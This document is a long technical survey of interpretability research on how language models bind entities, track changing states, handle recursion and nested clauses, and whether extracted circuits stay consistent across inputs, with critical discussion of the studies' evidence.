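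The mix of mechanisms stayed much the same until the text was about ten times longer. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on order, even though its information about order was becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens, that information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook material in the middle of long inputs. But the filler contains no people or objects to track, so the test shows the effect of distance more than that of having more entities to track.

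### Looking back in stories about belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied binding in a larger model and a harder task. They wrote stories in which two people each fill a container and may not see what the other does. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if she has no way of knowing about a container. The prompt explains these rules. Most of their results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but they also analysed Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

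In an earlier preprint, Prakash and colleagues reported that the 70-billion-parameter model was 95.7% accurate when the story doesn't mention who can see whom, and 99% accurate when it does. They ran the interventions only on stories for which the model answered correctly.

They propose that the model repeatedly uses an operation they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. It places one copy, the address, at an earlier token, next to content that might be useful later, and the other copy, the pointer, at a later token. An attention head at the later token compares the pointer with the addresses and retrieves the content beside the one that matches. In the cloakroom, the pointer is the ticket, the address is the number on the hanger, and the content is the coat. The model has to place addresses in advance because the question comes after the story.

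Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks:

1. The model stores at "coffee" that this drink goes with the second person and the second container, and that it is the second drink. The question supplies "second person, second container", which matches the address at "coffee". The model fetches "second drink".
2. The model uses "second drink" as a new pointer and fetches the word "coffee".

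To test the second step, Prakash and colleagues used another story, in which Carla first fills her cup with tea and then Bob fills his bottle with water. The question is again about Carla's cup, so the correct answer is tea. They copied the residual stream vector at the last token from this story into the original one. If the vector contains the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it contains only "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

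The model answered beer when the vector was swapped at any layer from 34 to 52, and tea in all 80 test cases when it was swapped at layer 56 or later. The model therefore stores the drink's position in the order for nearly 20 layers before it retrieves the word.

A second experiment tested the addresses. The other story had the same people and drinks, but with the two sentences in the opposite order. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at each drink with the vector for the same drink from this story. The vector at "beer" still represented beer but now carried the labels for second place. The question still referred to the second person and container, and the answer changed from coffee to beer. The replacement worked best between layers 33 and 38. Prakash and colleagues had located the relevant information in a 14-dimensional part of the residual stream, which is a small share of the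 vector.

The researchers also changed the order labels at the people and containers. This change alone should not affect the answer, because the model copies the changed labels into both the addresses and the pointers, so they still match. When the researchers also froze the vectors at the drinks, only the pointers changed, and the model again answered beer. The intervention worked between layers 20 and 34.

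#### Who can see whom

Some stories add that Carla can observe Bob's actions. Carla should then know what is in Bob's bottle, and the answer changes from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Prakash and colleagues took a story where she can't see him and swapped in vectors from one where she can:

| Vectors replaced | Layers at which the answer changes |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
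| The question and the answer prompt | After 31 |
| Both together | From 10 onwards |

The gap between layers 24 and 31 is the most informative part, because a swap at either place alone fails there, while swapping both works. A lookback predicts this, since replacing only the pointer or only the address would leave two copies that no longer match. If the information simply moved from one place to the other, a swap at one of them should work in every layer.

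It is less certain what the model fetches in this third lookback. It could be the observed person's position in the order, but each story had only two people, so the researchers could not rule out other possibilities.

Having only two people also limits the other results. In a list of two, everything is either first or last, the positions where *Mixing Mechanisms* found that order works best. The experiments show convincingly that a 70-billion-parameter model can use order to track who knows what, but not whether it would still do so with the tenth of 20 characters, where smaller models and others of similar size rely more on the words themselves.

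### A grid of people and relations

In most of these texts, each person has one relation to one thing. Real texts mention a person's birthplace, home and job, sometimes several sentences apart. A single order number can identify the person, but the model must also select the fact the question is about.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models use two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. In a text that gives the birthplace and current home of Sean and then Jose, the numbers form a grid:

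| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

They searched for the grid in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B using partial least squares regression, which finds the directions in the activations that best predict a set of labels. The labels here were the two numbers for each city or other attribute. Two to five directions in a middle layer were enough for an almost perfect fit. Plotted along the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

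Dai and colleagues also tested whether the models use these numbers. They asked questions by analogy, such as what Jose goes with if Sean goes with Perm. The model can answer by taking relation 2 from Perm and person 2 from Jose, then finding the attribute in that cell, Berlin. When they shifted the relation number at the example in the question by one, the logit of the original answer fell and the logit of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose. Shifting the person number, or either number at the last token, had corresponding effects. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while random directions made little difference.

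The model seems to set its relation numbers from the first person's facts and then apply them to later people. The relation number isn't just a count of the facts it has read about a person. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of facts for everyone but the first person, a regression trained on the shuffled texts still predicted the numbers in the original texts fairly well, with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit.

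The numbers aren't purely abstract either, because they reflect meaning as well as order. Attributes of relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", lay closer together in the grid than attributes of dissimilar relations, such as "hates being".

The grid also lies in a different part of the activation space for each subject area. Directions learned from texts about cities worked less well on some other subjects until Dai and colleagues added a correction equal to the average difference between the two sets of activations. They take the improvement as evidence that the grids share a structure. However, their formula gives a separate correction for each cell, so applying it requires knowing which cell an activation belongs to. That guarantees some improvement, which makes this much weaker evidence than the interventions.

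The texts are synthetic, though a language model paraphrased some of them to make them more natural. When Dai and colleagues tested a dataset of real documents, they found the grid in cases that resembled their training texts. They didn't study what determines which words get numbers, or what happens when a word that is an attribute in one sentence becomes the subject of the next.

### When the boxes swap contents

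None of these accounts covers facts that change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies the simplest such change, a swap. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is then told to swap the items in boxes S and R and asked what Box R contains. The correct answer is now the sock.

The model might update its record of the boxes when it reads about the swap. Or it might keep the original record, store the swap separately, and apply it when asked a question. Under the second hypothesis, which Oh and Demberg call retrieval-conditioned rebinding, the markers 0, 1 and 2 stay with the rabbit, sock and toy. When asked about Box R, the model starts with marker 0, changes it to marker 1 because of the swap, and retrieves the sock from its original place in the text.

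They tested this by copying activations from a text with different contents, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon where the answer begins. If the model had already updated all the boxes by the full stop, copying activations there should change the answer about every box, but it affected only the box in the question. Copying at the colon had a stronger effect, which covered all three boxes. This favours the second hypothesis and agrees with the earlier finding that classifiers could not consistently read the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B.

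Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the attention heads involved in four models. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions on which the right object scores highest among the candidates:

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
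| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

One group of these heads appears to determine which position in the list the model retrieves from. The researchers took a second text in which the answer was the first object in the list and copied only this group's attention patterns into the original text, where the first object is the rabbit. In Gemma2-9B, this raised the rabbit's logit by 6.79. In a control, the second text had a different object in the sock's place, and copying the patterns raised that object's logit by only 0.26. The heads therefore pass on a location and hardly any information about the object there. Of the four models, only Llama3.2-3B lacked such a group.

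If these heads match markers, changing the marker in either the query or the keys should redirect them. Making both changes together should cancel out the effect, as in Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of both sets of IDs. In Gemma2-9B, changing the query redirected the heads' strongest attention to the new marker in 47% of cases, and changing the keys did so in 31%. Changing both did so in 12%, not far from the 6% for random changes.

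The other models fit this account less well. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and changing both sides did not restore the original attention. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models carry the marker mainly in the keys. They count Gemma3-12B as a weak case of the matching found in Gemma2-9B, but changing its query redirected the strongest attention in only 4% of cases, compared with 8% for random changes. The evidence for matching at this level of detail therefore comes mostly from one model. Oh and Demberg's estimates also assume that markers add linearly to the vectors, so they could have missed a marker that takes another form.

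### A refinement or a replacement?

Much of the later work adds details that the original account left out. Feng and Steinhardt didn't specify what a binding ID consists of, and order is a good answer for short lists. The lookback experiments show how attention uses the ID, and the grid gives it a second coordinate. Rebinding adds a step in which the model changes the ID before the lookup. All of this is consistent with the idea that models mark the things that belong together and match the marks later.

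The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are harder to reconcile with the original hypothesis, which says that the vector at "France" contributes the country and an ID to the answer, and that the ID has nothing to do with the name Alice. If the vector at "ale" carries Ann's name, that claim is false. Feng and Steinhardt could get almost perfect results without noticing this because most of their texts had two pairs, for which order is enough. In longer lists, their mechanism is one of three, and in the middle of the list it often isn't the one that determines the answer.

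The structure has so far been more stable across models than across inputs. The mixture of mechanisms looks similar in models with 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, but going from three groups to 20 within the same model changes which mechanism determines the answer. Testing the two-pair account on larger models, without adding groups, would have kept confirming it.

This affects anyone who wants to use such a structure to monitor a model. A probe that reads pairings from order markers could work perfectly on texts about two people, but in the middle of a longer list it could assign a person's facts to the next or previous person, even while the model still answers correctly from the names. Feng and colleagues' probes already had trouble telling the second person from the third. It is also unknown how the newer accounts combine. None of these studies tested whether the grid's person number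 becomes less precise in a long list, or whether a model can still apply a swap when it can no longer identify exactly which box was seventh.

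## Do transformers learn recursive procedures or shortcuts?

A text can describe many swaps of the contents of boxes, each applied to the result of the one before. To handle any number of swaps, a model needs a procedure it can reapply to its own output. A recursive function works this way. It solves a problem by calling itself on smaller and smaller versions until it reaches one it can solve directly.

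Adding 1 to a binary number is a simple example. Write s for the function and b for all the digits before the last one:

s(1) = 10

s(b0) = b1

s(b1) = s(b)0

The first two rules end the computation. The third changes the last digit from 1 to 0 and calls s again on the remaining digits, which amounts to carrying a one. For 1011, the binary form of 11, this gives

s(1011) = s(101)0 = s(10)00 = 1100

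which is the binary form of 12. The function called itself twice, so the recursion depth is 2.

A shortcut without recursion also gives the right answer for every number that contains a 0. It finds the last 0, copies everything before it, changes that 0 to a 1, and fills the rest with 0s. The two procedures differ on a number like 111, whose successor is 1000, because the shortcut has no 0 to find. Correct answers on numbers that contain a 0 therefore don't show which procedure a network uses.

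### What small transformers learn about adding one

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers, not large pretrained language models, on this task. Each had a two-layer encoder to read the input and a two-layer decoder to write the output, with two attention heads per layer. The models learned only from numbers up to about 131,000, each paired with its successor. Some were given the digits in the usual order and others in reverse.

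One attention head in the last decoder layer behaved differently once the model reached the digits that recursion would change. Zhang and colleagues called it a recursion head. In the usual order, it attended to the last digit before the run of 0s and kept attending to it until the end. In reverse order, it attended to the 1s the model had already written.

The name overstates what the head does. Zhang and colleagues altered the decoder's input while it was writing to find out what it relied on. With the digits in the usual order, the model could still finish correctly after they changed digits it had already written. It depended much more on the vectors that mark each digit's position. When they moved the position marker that comes just before the run of 0s, the model immediately wrote a 1 followed by 0s. When they moved the marker for the end of the number, it stopped writing.

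As in the shortcut described above, the model had apparently worked out two positions from the input, one for the new 1 and one for the end, and the decoder followed them. Models trained in reverse order took another shortcut. They wrote 0s until the output contained a 1, then copied the remaining digits. When Zhang and colleagues changed one of the 0s to a 1, so that the 1 came too early, the model copied the rest correctly in about 93% of cases.

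These shortcuts are still abstract causal structures, even though they are not recursive. Each has a few variables and a rule that predicts what happens when someone changes those variables. A model can therefore have a discoverable structure that differs from the one a programmer would write.

Zhang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations to look for signs of recursion. One predicted from the encoder's average vector whether a number required recursion. It was right for 51–66% of new numbers, where guessing would give about 50%. Another predicted the total recursion depth with 13–14% accuracy. The depth at each digit was easier to predict from the decoder, with accuracies of 53–54% in the usual order and 32–37% in reverse. The first two results are weak evidence against recursion, and less convincing than the interventions, because averaging over all the digits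 can obscure information about position.

The shortcut also explains the errors. The models kept failing on numbers made entirely of 1s, which have the greatest recursion depth for their length. In the usual order, the model got every one of these wrong. In 91% of all its failures, the answer was one 0 too short, as if it had given 100 as the successor of 111. Zhang and colleagues describe this as correctly predicting 91% of failures. But the shortcut predicts only which numbers will be difficult. They worked out the reason for the missing digit by looking at the errors, so the figure measures how well their account explains the failures more than how well it predicted them.

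Training affected what the models learned. With a high learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, the recursion head gradually appeared. With a low learning rate it did not appear, and the model followed the shortcut less reliably on longer numbers. The data also mattered, because only one number of each length consists entirely of 1s, which makes these cases rare. In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) added extra copies of the rare cases to the training data. The models improved considerably on these cases and did about as well as before on the rest. As they point out, however, choosing the right cases to add requires knowing what algorithm the model has learned.

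### Two calls at every branch

The successor function calls itself at most once per step, while listing the contents of a tree takes two calls at each branch, one for the left side and one for the right. Suppose a tree has *a* at the top, with *c* below it to the left and *t* to the right. A preorder traversal lists the top first, then the left side, then the right, which gives *a, c, t*. An inorder traversal lists the top between the two sides, which gives *c, a, t*.

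Zhang and colleagues trained similar small models on 20,000 trees and tested them on 1,000 trees with new shapes. The models learned preorder traversal but failed completely at inorder traversal, although the two recursive functions are almost identical. The difference comes from the input format, which listed each tree as a bracketed expression already in preorder. A model could solve preorder by copying the letters and skipping the brackets, but it had no comparable shortcut for inorder. Attention patterns suggest that the models did use this shortcut.

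The models did better on inorder traversal when they had to carry out only a few steps at a time, but they learned the full preorder traversal better than its separate steps. Patching individual heads showed that the heads that track brackets and those that copy letters mattered most. The models' methods depended on depth. For two steps, a model could copy the top letter from the start of a bracketed group. For three steps, it had to keep track of several parent letters, and it began attending to brackets in its own earlier output. Adding attention heads let the models handle more complex trees. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models learned a pattern for each depth, rather than a counter that would work at any depth.

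They also fine-tuned some small pretrained models on the successor task. Pretraining on program code helped, perhaps because code contains many nested structures. GPT-4, given ten examples in its prompt, succeeded on the first attempt in at most 45% of trials. That result is now dated, and it doesn't show what GPT-4 was computing.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

A transformer can also unroll a recursion by using one layer for each call. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) found such a mechanism in a model trained from scratch to find paths through trees. The model has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small. Given the connections in a 16-node tree, the root and a goal node, it writes the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000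 new trees.

Going down from the root, the model would have to choose a branch at every fork. Going up from the goal requires no choices, because each node has only one parent. The model goes up, a strategy called backward chaining. Suppose the tree contains the connections Root→A, A→C and C→G, and the goal is G. The model finds the first step like this:

1. In layer 1, the head copies the start of each connection to its end, so the vector at G also records C. It also copies the goal, G, to the last token.
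2. In layer 2, the head at the last token finds the connection that ends in G and copies its start, C.
3. In layer 3, the head does the same for C and gets A.
4. In layer 4, the head reaches the root. The model outputs A, the node just below it.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this "deduction heads". They are like the induction heads in the names circuit but work backwards. If "A B" appeared earlier, a deduction head at a later B retrieves A.

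Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be equivalent if a hypothesis is correct. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two steps above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position, even if they differ elsewhere. The model kept close to 100% of its performance after these swaps on paths of up to five steps. This is strong evidence for the account, because the account specifies what each layer contributes, and performance would have dropped if the head's output had contained anything else important.

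The limit is five steps because the model uses its first layer to prepare the connections. For longer paths, the model also runs backward chaining from other nodes in parallel. It stores the results at tokens that are no longer needed, such as commas, and combines them at the last token. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at these storage tokens with vectors from other trees. This made no difference for paths of up to four steps, very little for five, and a large difference for longer ones.

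As a fallback, the model also favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The last two heads do this by raising the score of the node where each connection starts and lowering the score of the node where it ends, ignoring connections that start at the current node. For most nodes within the tree, the increases and decreases roughly cancel. A child of the current node avoids the decrease, so it gets a higher score if it has children. This is often a good guess on a long path, but it doesn't involve finding the goal.

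One model therefore contains both a procedure and a shortcut, and which one matters depends on the path's length. Backward chaining is closer to recursion than the shortcuts for adding one, since each step applies the same operation to the previous result. But each layer has its own weights, so the model has to learn the operation separately in each layer, and it can't apply the operation more times in one pass than it has layers.

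A model that writes down intermediate steps can avoid this limit. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses the same kind of task for models that first write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it. Brinkmann and colleagues' model had to trace that whole path internally. They analysed it only on prompts that listed the connections from the leaves up to the root, and they caution that large language models may not use similar mechanisms.

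### Combining moves in groups

Path-finding looks up fixed connections, but when a text moves objects around repeatedly, a model has to combine the moves. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order of the objects. The five-object version is demanding because many other tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten as problems of this kind.

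The obvious recursive method is to take the order after the previous move and apply the next move to it. A transformer that did this one layer at a time would need about 100 layers. But moves can be combined before anyone knows the starting order. For four moves a, b, c and d, a network can combine a with b and c with d at the same time, then combine the two results:

abcd = (ab)(cd)

Each layer can double the number of moves combined, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. They compared four possibilities:

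| Algorithm | How it works | Layers needed for 100 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one move after another | About 100 |
| Parallel | Computes the result from all the moves together | A fixed number, whatever the length |
| Associative | Combines moves in groups that double in size | About 7 |
| Parity-associative | Works out early whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then finds the rest by combining groups | About 7 |

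The last method uses parity. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps it takes is either always odd or always even. A transformer can easily count the odd rearrangements in a sequence, and whether that count is odd or even rules out half of the possible final orders. With three objects, this leaves three of the six.

To tell these algorithms apart, Li and colleagues took two sequences that differed only in their first move. They ran the model on one sequence and, in a chosen layer, replaced the vectors at the beginning with those from the other. If the model then gave the other sequence's answer, the information about the first move was still in the replaced part. This information should move one token further in each layer if the model uses the sequential algorithm, and the distance should double in each layer if it uses the associative one.

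Li and colleagues found the doubling in models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. Some models also had a range of layers where the swap restored everything about the answer except its parity, as the parity-associative algorithm predicts. In these models, classifiers could read the parity from early layers, and some early heads attended to the odd moves. In the other models, classifiers could read the parity only in the last layer or not at all. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm. They note that a model using one of the algorithms must pass its tests, but passing them doesn't prove that the model uses it. The actual mechanism may therefore include steps that none of the four algorithms describes.

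The order of the training data alone could determine which of the two algorithms a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those without pretraining tended to learn the parity version. Li and colleagues could also steer a model toward the parity version by first training it to predict parity.

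Both algorithms were almost perfectly accurate on sequences up to about the training length, but accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. Models with the associative algorithm generally stayed accurate at greater lengths than those with the parity version. The parity models could still get the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right.

So an auditor who found the algorithm in one model couldn't assume that another model used it, even if both had the same architecture and dataset. These models were small and trained specifically for the task. Li and colleagues suggest that pretrained models might reuse such mechanisms, but leave open whether any do so when following a story.

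The entity-binding texts mostly required an easier kind of tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems by the kind of change they involve. The easiest involve facts that never change once stated, such as the country each person lives in. In harder problems, new values overwrite old ones, and the hardest allow unrestricted interactions between variables. A mechanism that works for the easiest kind may not work for the others.

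### Clauses inside clauses

Natural language is recursive because a clause can contain another clause. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" agrees with "man" and "are" agrees with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 preferred the right verb form in such sentences.

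The models did well when the inner noun and verb were next to each other, as in "the man holds", and the largest made almost no mistakes on either verb. When three words, such as "near the cabinet", separated the noun from the verb, the models made far more errors on the inner verb. In one condition, they chose the wrong form more than half the time.

That condition has a singular noun between two plural ones, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets". The right verb is "holds", but the models preferred "hold". A model that had lost track of the subject should score about 50%, so a lower score suggests a bias towards the wrong answer, and the models did have a general bias towards plural verbs. They also stayed above chance on the outer verb in every condition, although it was further from its noun. The result is good evidence that these models didn't reliably use sentence structure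 to match verbs to nouns. The comparison with people is less certain, because the earlier experiment in which people scored above chance used Italian.

Andrew Lampinen later questioned the comparison for another reason. People in such experiments get instructions and practice, while the models had to complete the sentences without either. He tested Chinchilla, a much larger language model from DeepMind, and found that putting a few example sentences in the prompt removed much of the deficit. The poor scores therefore did not show that large transformers can't handle nested clauses. But the better scores don't show how the model handles them, since the examples might activate a general procedure or a pattern that works only for this type of sentence.

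*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models rely on grammar or plausibility. It uses 360 sentences with up to six levels of complexity, in pairs where one sentence describes something plausible and the other doesn't. A model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both. The accuracy of six models fell as complexity increased, and the gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened. As with the tree model's fallback, the shortcut of relying on plausibility had more effect when nesting was deeper. Models that reason in writing before they answer were more accurate, but their reasoning still sometimes led to the plausible reading instead of the grammatical one.

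*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model can apply one grammatical rule to the output of another. LLaMA3-8B was fine-tuned on transformations such as turning a sentence into the passive and then into a question. The model did poorly on pairs of transformations it had not seen together in training, though it improved when training included the intermediate sentences. The paper suggests that the model partly treats each pair as one long transformation. The fine-tuning dataset was small, so the result may not show what the model could learn from more examples.

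All of this evidence about language is behavioural. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that causal interventions could help constrain theories of linguistic competence, the knowledge of rules that underlies a speaker's performance. Few studies seem to have used such interventions to examine how pretrained models process nested structures.

One of them concerns brackets in program code, a simple form of nesting in which the model has to close as many brackets as are still open. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, examined models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found many attention heads and neurons that each make their own prediction. Some promote the right token on a wide range of inputs. Others promote wrong tokens, and the model makes a mistake when they dominate. Steering the models' internal components raised the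 accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100%. A model that fails every test can therefore still contain parts that solve the task, which makes the below-chance scores on nested clauses harder to interpret. But components that each promote a token don't amount to a recursive procedure, and nobody seems to have found backward chaining of the kind Brinkmann and colleagues describe in a large pretrained model.

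### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Researchers have a similar dispute about arithmetic. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the logits of answers that fit. On this account, only the neurons' combined effect gives the right answer. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that models add with trigonometry, representing numbers partly as angles, like the positions of a clock hand, and combining the angles to get the sum.

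Both accounts can be true because they describe different levels of the network. For example, on a dial with ten marks, 17 sits at 7 and 25 sits at 5, and adding their angles gives 2, the last digit of 42. Other dials and a rough estimate of the sum would narrow the answer down to 42. A neuron that helps add these angles might be active mainly when the sum ends in 2, so someone studying only that neuron would call it a heuristic about last digits.

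In the permutation models, parity is likewise both a heuristic that only rules out half of the answers and one step of an algorithm that gets the whole answer right. Li and colleagues conclude that models may use both heuristic features and structured solutions to solve complex tasks.

The two accounts conflict only if one of them is meant to be complete. If the neurons together carry out a general rule for addition, turning the ten-mark dial for 17 forward by one mark should change the last digit of the answer from 2 to 3, and the same turn should work for other pairs of numbers. If the model relies on a loose collection of patterns, the turn should work for some pairs and fail for others that look just as easy. The benchmark's search for a carried digit can't distinguish the two accounts, because neither requires the model to carry.

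## Does a circuit stay the same when the inputs change?

A model that adds with one general rule should use the same parts of the network for 17 + 25 and 68 + 14, while a model that relies on a collection of patterns could use different parts for different sums. To find out which a model does, researchers extract its circuit for each kind of input and compare the circuits.

The quickest comparison counts shared parts. If A and B are the sets of components or connections in two circuits, their overlap, or Jaccard index, is

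J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. Two circuits that each contain a random 5% of a model's connections would score about 0.03, so an overlap of 0.4 is far above chance.

A slower way to compare circuits is to test whether they transfer. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit they found on one kind of input, then measure how well that circuit works on the other kind.

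The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose head 1 finds the word to copy and head 9 writes it, and head 1 can reach head 9 through head 3 or head 5 alone. A search on common words happens to keep the route 1 → 3 → 9, and a search on rare words keeps 1 → 5 → 9. The circuits share two of four heads (J = 0.5) and no connections (J = 0), yet each copies both kinds of word equally well. Anyone looking only at the overlap would conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words, when each search has only removed a different redundant head.

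Overlap can also overstate how similar two circuits are, because the same head can be part of both but pass on different information in each.

### One circuit for every example

Circuit searches usually average over many examples, which hides how much the examples differ. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard grade-school science questions. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

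They searched for circuits with attribution patching (using integrated gradients) and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total importance as it passes back through the layers. Each circuit consisted of the highest-scoring 10% of units. In one version, the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and each model had between 234 and 1,188 of them. In the other, the units were single MLP neurons, and each model had at least 229,000.

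A task's circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. If C_i is the circuit for example i, consistency is

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit and recorded how far accuracy fell. They subtracted the average fall on the same task when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits:

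| Units | Search method | Median reuse | Extra damage from the task's own circuit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Attribution patching | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | Attribution patching | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of large units hardly change between examples of a task, but they also hardly change between tasks. When the units are single neurons, each task has its own circuit, but few neurons recur across its examples. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits built from sparse autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits, though Li and Subramani call this result preliminary.

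The MLP layers explain much of the first pattern. In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six attribution-patching circuits. Fourteen were whole MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Removing many whole MLP layers leaves a model hardly able to do anything, so the damage is similar whichever task's circuit is removed. This shows that whole layers are too coarse a unit for telling tasks apart, but it is weaker evidence about whether the tasks share an algorithm. Addition was an exception. The components in its circuit that were not in the paired task's circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

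The low figures for neurons also need careful interpretation. Four per cent of a neuron circuit is still about a thousand neurons, and on most tasks ablating the recurring neurons did far more damage than ablating the same number at random. The names task was again an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also measured which neurons recur, not whether the neurons used for one example would work for another. By that measure, the routes through heads 3 and 5 in the invented case above would count as inconsistent.

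Measured by overlap, the circuits of heads and layers differed more between search methods than between tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while attribution patching's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

These findings complicate an argument Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick made in 2023. They reported that the names circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that the shared parts might be ones that every task needs. The objection is fair, but the shared parts they found were mostly MLP layers, whereas the 78% refers to attention heads. Measuring how many heads the names circuit shares with the circuit for an unrelated task in GPT-2 Medium would show how unusual the 78% is.

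### New versions of the same task

In 2024, Nainani and colleagues varied the prompts for the names circuit in GPT-2 small, for example by repeating the right name as well as the wrong one. They reported that the model still reused all of the circuit's components and added only some connections leading into them. But when Franco and colleagues traced the circuit prompt by prompt in 2026, they found that the circuits fell into families according to the prompt template, and that the same head could carry different signals in different families.

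Rai and colleagues tested such variation across four tasks. They first tested whether a circuit search would reveal two mechanisms in one dataset. In Llama-3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither could perform the other's task. They then searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on binding, compared with 0.60 for the binding circuit.

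The circuit's connections showed that it combined two mechanisms, which a researcher could not have told from these scores. Of the connections, 28% appeared in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

The same could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the number of people, the grammar or the kind of item while keeping the problem the same. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on 200 prompts from a related variant. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than chance variation between test prompts would explain. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B:

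| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The largest group transferred in one direction only. One mechanism might include the other, or the two might only partly overlap. The loss in faithfulness can be large. In the binding task, Qwen2.5 7B's circuit for questions about the first entity in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits also fell with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. This fits the finding that models retrieve an entity differently depending on its position in the list.

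Across the whole set, however, overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they list the connections that account for 99% of the attribution. They compress each list to 20 numbers, group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm, and find one circuit per group. The procedure does not use task or variant labels.

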